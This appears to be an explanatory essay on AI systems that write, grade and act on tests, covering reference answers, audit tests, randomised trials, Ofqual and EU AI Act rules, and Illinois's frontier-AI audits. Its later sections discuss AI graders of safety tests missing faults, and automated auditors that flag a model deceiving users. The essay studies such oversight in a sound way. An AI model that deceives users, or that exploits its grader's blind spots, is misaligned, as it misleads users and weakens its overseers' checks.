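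Graders did much better when they were given a correct answer written by a person. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with human annotators when using human-written answers than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did when using model-written ones. Both graders are now old, but the reason for the result should still apply. A grader that has a trustworthy answer to compare against doesn't have to solve the problem itself, so it is less likely to repeat the test-taker's mistake.

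Writing reference answers takes a modest amount of work because they can be reused. A benchmark of 500 questions needs 500 answers, whether the developer tests one model or 100. A tutor that writes new questions every day would need new answers every day, which is much harder to arrange. Essay questions also have no single correct answer, so a grader with one model essay might penalise a good argument that takes another approach.

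Another developer's model costs less than human answers, but it provides much less independent evidence than its separate origin suggests, since Kohli's nine graders were worth only about two independent ones. Its grades can also differ substantially from human ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reported this after three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, took the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals tribunal and were graded by both another model and human examiners.

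A second model is most useful for deciding which answers people should check. If two graders disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 answers, people can start with those. They should also read a random sample of the other 9,000, because any errors the graders share will be among those.

Casabianca and colleagues discuss a different use for several AI scores when human ratings are unavailable. Combining scores from different kinds of system could cover more of the construct, for example if one measures grammar and another assesses the argument. The combined score would still leave out anything that none of the systems measures.

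A program that checks answers avoids most of these problems, but people still have to decide what it should accept. Williamson gives the example of a question whose answer is "oxygen". A rule that gives a mark only to students who write the word treats every student alike, but the examiner must choose which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts. Unlike the judgments of a language model, these decisions are easy for an outsider to read and challenge.

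### Trying out questions on real candidates

Candidates' answers can reveal a misleading question that experts approved, as they did after the California bar exam. The test developer checks how many candidates get each question right and whether stronger candidates do better on it (its discrimination).

Estimating a question's discrimination precisely takes more students than most schools have. Measured as a correlation, discrimination is uncertain by about ±0.36 with 30 students and about ±0.1 with 400. One class's answers can reveal that everyone misread the question, but they usually can't distinguish a mediocre question from a good one. A company whose tutor serves thousands of classes could easily do so if it gave them all the same question.

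AI marking is harder for exam boards to check. According to Williamson, they rarely reuse or pre-test questions in England's main school exams, so nobody has real answers to a new question until students sit the exam. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who recommend testing an automated grader on each exam's own questions and comparing its marks with human ones. They concede that this is a "major hurdle" and removes much of the benefit.

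Discrimination also can't show that the whole test measures the wrong skill. If every question rewards quotation, students who quote well will do well on each question and on the whole test, so every question will appear to discriminate well.

### Designing an audit test

An audit test checks whether gains on a test written by an AI system also appear on a test that system did not write. One example is England's National Reference Test, which a sample of schools gives to students shortly before their GCSEs, the national exams at 16. It reuses confidential questions, and neither students nor schools get results, so they have little reason to prepare for it. Ofqual says the 2026 results show a long-term trend of slightly improved attainment in mathematics but not in English. It told exam boards to take the results into account when setting some mathematics grade boundaries.

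An audit test for an AI tutor could work similarly. It should start from the school's own account of good writing, because a test based on the tutor's rubric would share the rubric's gaps. The audit needs new topics, tasks in unfamiliar formats, and markers who don't know which students used the tutor. Some questions should stay the same from year to year so that results are comparable.

An audit can divide 60 short questions among students so that each answers 15, which covers four times as much material in the same lesson as giving everyone the same 15. This works for estimating a school's average but gives a poor estimate of any one student's ability.

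A low audit result can be misleading if the audit doesn't test what the tutor taught. This is one explanation for why tutoring programs did so much better on local tests than on standardized ones. Whoever writes the audit should list in advance the skills the tutor is supposed to improve and the questions that measure them.

The audit also stops being independent once people use it to make repeated choices. Suppose an AI developer trains 20 versions of a model that would all get 70% right in the long run, and tests each on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 2.7 percentage points too high by luck. A developer who releases that version needs new questions to measure how good it is. Keeping the questions secret from the model doesn't solve this, because the developer is still using the scores to choose a version.

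### Trials of the remedy

An audit test might show that students improved, but they might have improved without the tutor. A randomised trial checks for this by giving the tutor's exercises to some students and ordinary lessons to others, then comparing both groups on an outcome the tutor had no part in measuring. AI developers can do something similar by training copies of a model with and without the new examples.

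The choice of test greatly affects how many students a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.73, the average for tutoring programs on local tests, a trial needs about 30 students per group. To detect an effect of 0.13, the average on standardized tests, it needs about 930 per group. That rises to about 5,000 if schools assign whole classes of 30 and 15% of the variation in scores is between classes, although adjusting for students' earlier scores would reduce it. Researchers with a small budget therefore have a strong reason to use local tests, which exaggerate gains.

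A trial can show that a remedy failed without showing why. The tutor may have marked the essays badly, chosen the wrong exercises or chosen good exercises that students skipped. The trial also tests only the version of the tutor that students used, and the company may replace the underlying model before the results arrive.

### Exam rules in England and the European Union

Companies that sell a tutor or a model have little reason to pay for a check that could embarrass them, so some regulators require one. In England, Ofqual (2024) told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Marking decisions require human judgment, and Ofqual was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", and that the rule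 also covers work that schools and colleges mark towards Gateway's qualifications. Ofqual published an updated policy in July 2026, and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* quotes its statement that the regulatory approach "remains the same".

The rule leaves open how much a person has to do. Williamson describes this as a key question for regulators, and asks whether experts who only monitor the statistics of automated marks would count as reviewing them. The rule is about marking, so it does not by itself stop an exam board from having AI draft the questions. It also does not cover an AI tutor that only sets classroom exercises, because Ofqual regulates qualifications and national assessments.

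Some in the industry want to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, and the system sent low-confidence answers to people. This approach could save a lot of work, but it relies on the AI's confidence being low when its mark is likely to be wrong. Williamson warns that a model's stated confidence may not match its accuracy, and that students whose answers go to a person may in practice be marked by slightly different criteria.

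Universities have another reason to keep people involved in marking. According to Wonkhe, the body that hears student complaints cannot overrule a university's academic judgment, but it can examine who or what decided a mark. A university that lets AI do the marking may therefore lose some of its protection against appeals, which would give students a useful outside check.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate what students have learned, including when the results steer further learning. The imaginary writing tutor closely fits this description. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records, meet an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible, but providers of educational systems normally assess their own compliance. The Act does not require a human to mark each answer, and it sets no minimum level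 of agreement with human markers.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in education. The law firm COBALT attributes the delay to technical standards, official guidelines and arrangements for assessing compliance that are still unfinished. The standards will be important because they could either require evidence from real students' work or accept the provider's own tests.

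### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year. Its law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Cooley, 2026). For these developers, the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require audits.

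The auditor must have expertise in the safety of such models. Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer other than a fee that does not depend on the result. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report.

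These are sensible protections, although the developer still hires and pays the auditor. The audit's scope is a bigger limitation. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage severe risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor assesses the company's internal controls for compliance.

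If a developer's framework says that one of its models will grade safety tests of another, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test it promised and kept proper records without noticing that the grader missed half the faults. An auditor who also scored a random sample of transcripts would be much more likely to notice. Summaries of the law do not describe a requirement to do this, so whether auditors do it may depend largely on what they come to regard as good practice.

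### When a closed loop is good enough

Checking can cost more than the AI system itself. Casabianca and colleagues point out that gathering the evidence to justify using a language model's marks is slow and expensive. Scoring 200 essays at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is 2% of the time needed to score all 10,000 but far too much for one teacher. A teacher who scores ten essays could estimate the tutor's bias only to within about 0.6 points, so the tutor's developer or a group of schools should run the larger check and share the results.

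A closed loop is acceptable without such a check for many everyday uses. If an AI tutor assigns the wrong exercise on quoting sources, the student may lose half an hour, and the teacher can assign something else. Several studies that Williamson reviews similarly find AI marking promising for feedback or low-stakes tests but not ready for high-stakes ones.

A decision is only reversible in practice if someone has a reason to look at it again. A student wrongly placed in a support group may stay there all year if nobody reviews the placement. Schools could make such placements expire after a few weeks unless a teacher renews them. Small mistakes can also add up, since half an hour a week on the wrong exercises comes to 18 hours over a 36-week school year.

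Letting one AI system write the test, grade it and prescribe the remedy is safer when the answers can be checked, as in an arithmetic quiz or a programming exercise with tests that people wrote. The system can then be trusted to grade the answers, but a teacher still needs to decide whether the student should practise arithmetic. If the marks will be used to decide who graduates or which school loses funding, someone outside the system also needs to check what the test covers, even if the marking is perfect.

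AI developers can reasonably use a closed loop to search for faults. If an automated auditor reports that a model deceived a user, a person can check the report by reading the conversation. A finding that the model behaved well is harder to verify, because any faults the grader missed are in conversations it did not flag. If people read 300 of those at random and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged conversations contain one. For a model that will hold millions of conversations a day, a fault rate just below 1% could still mean tens of thousands of failures.
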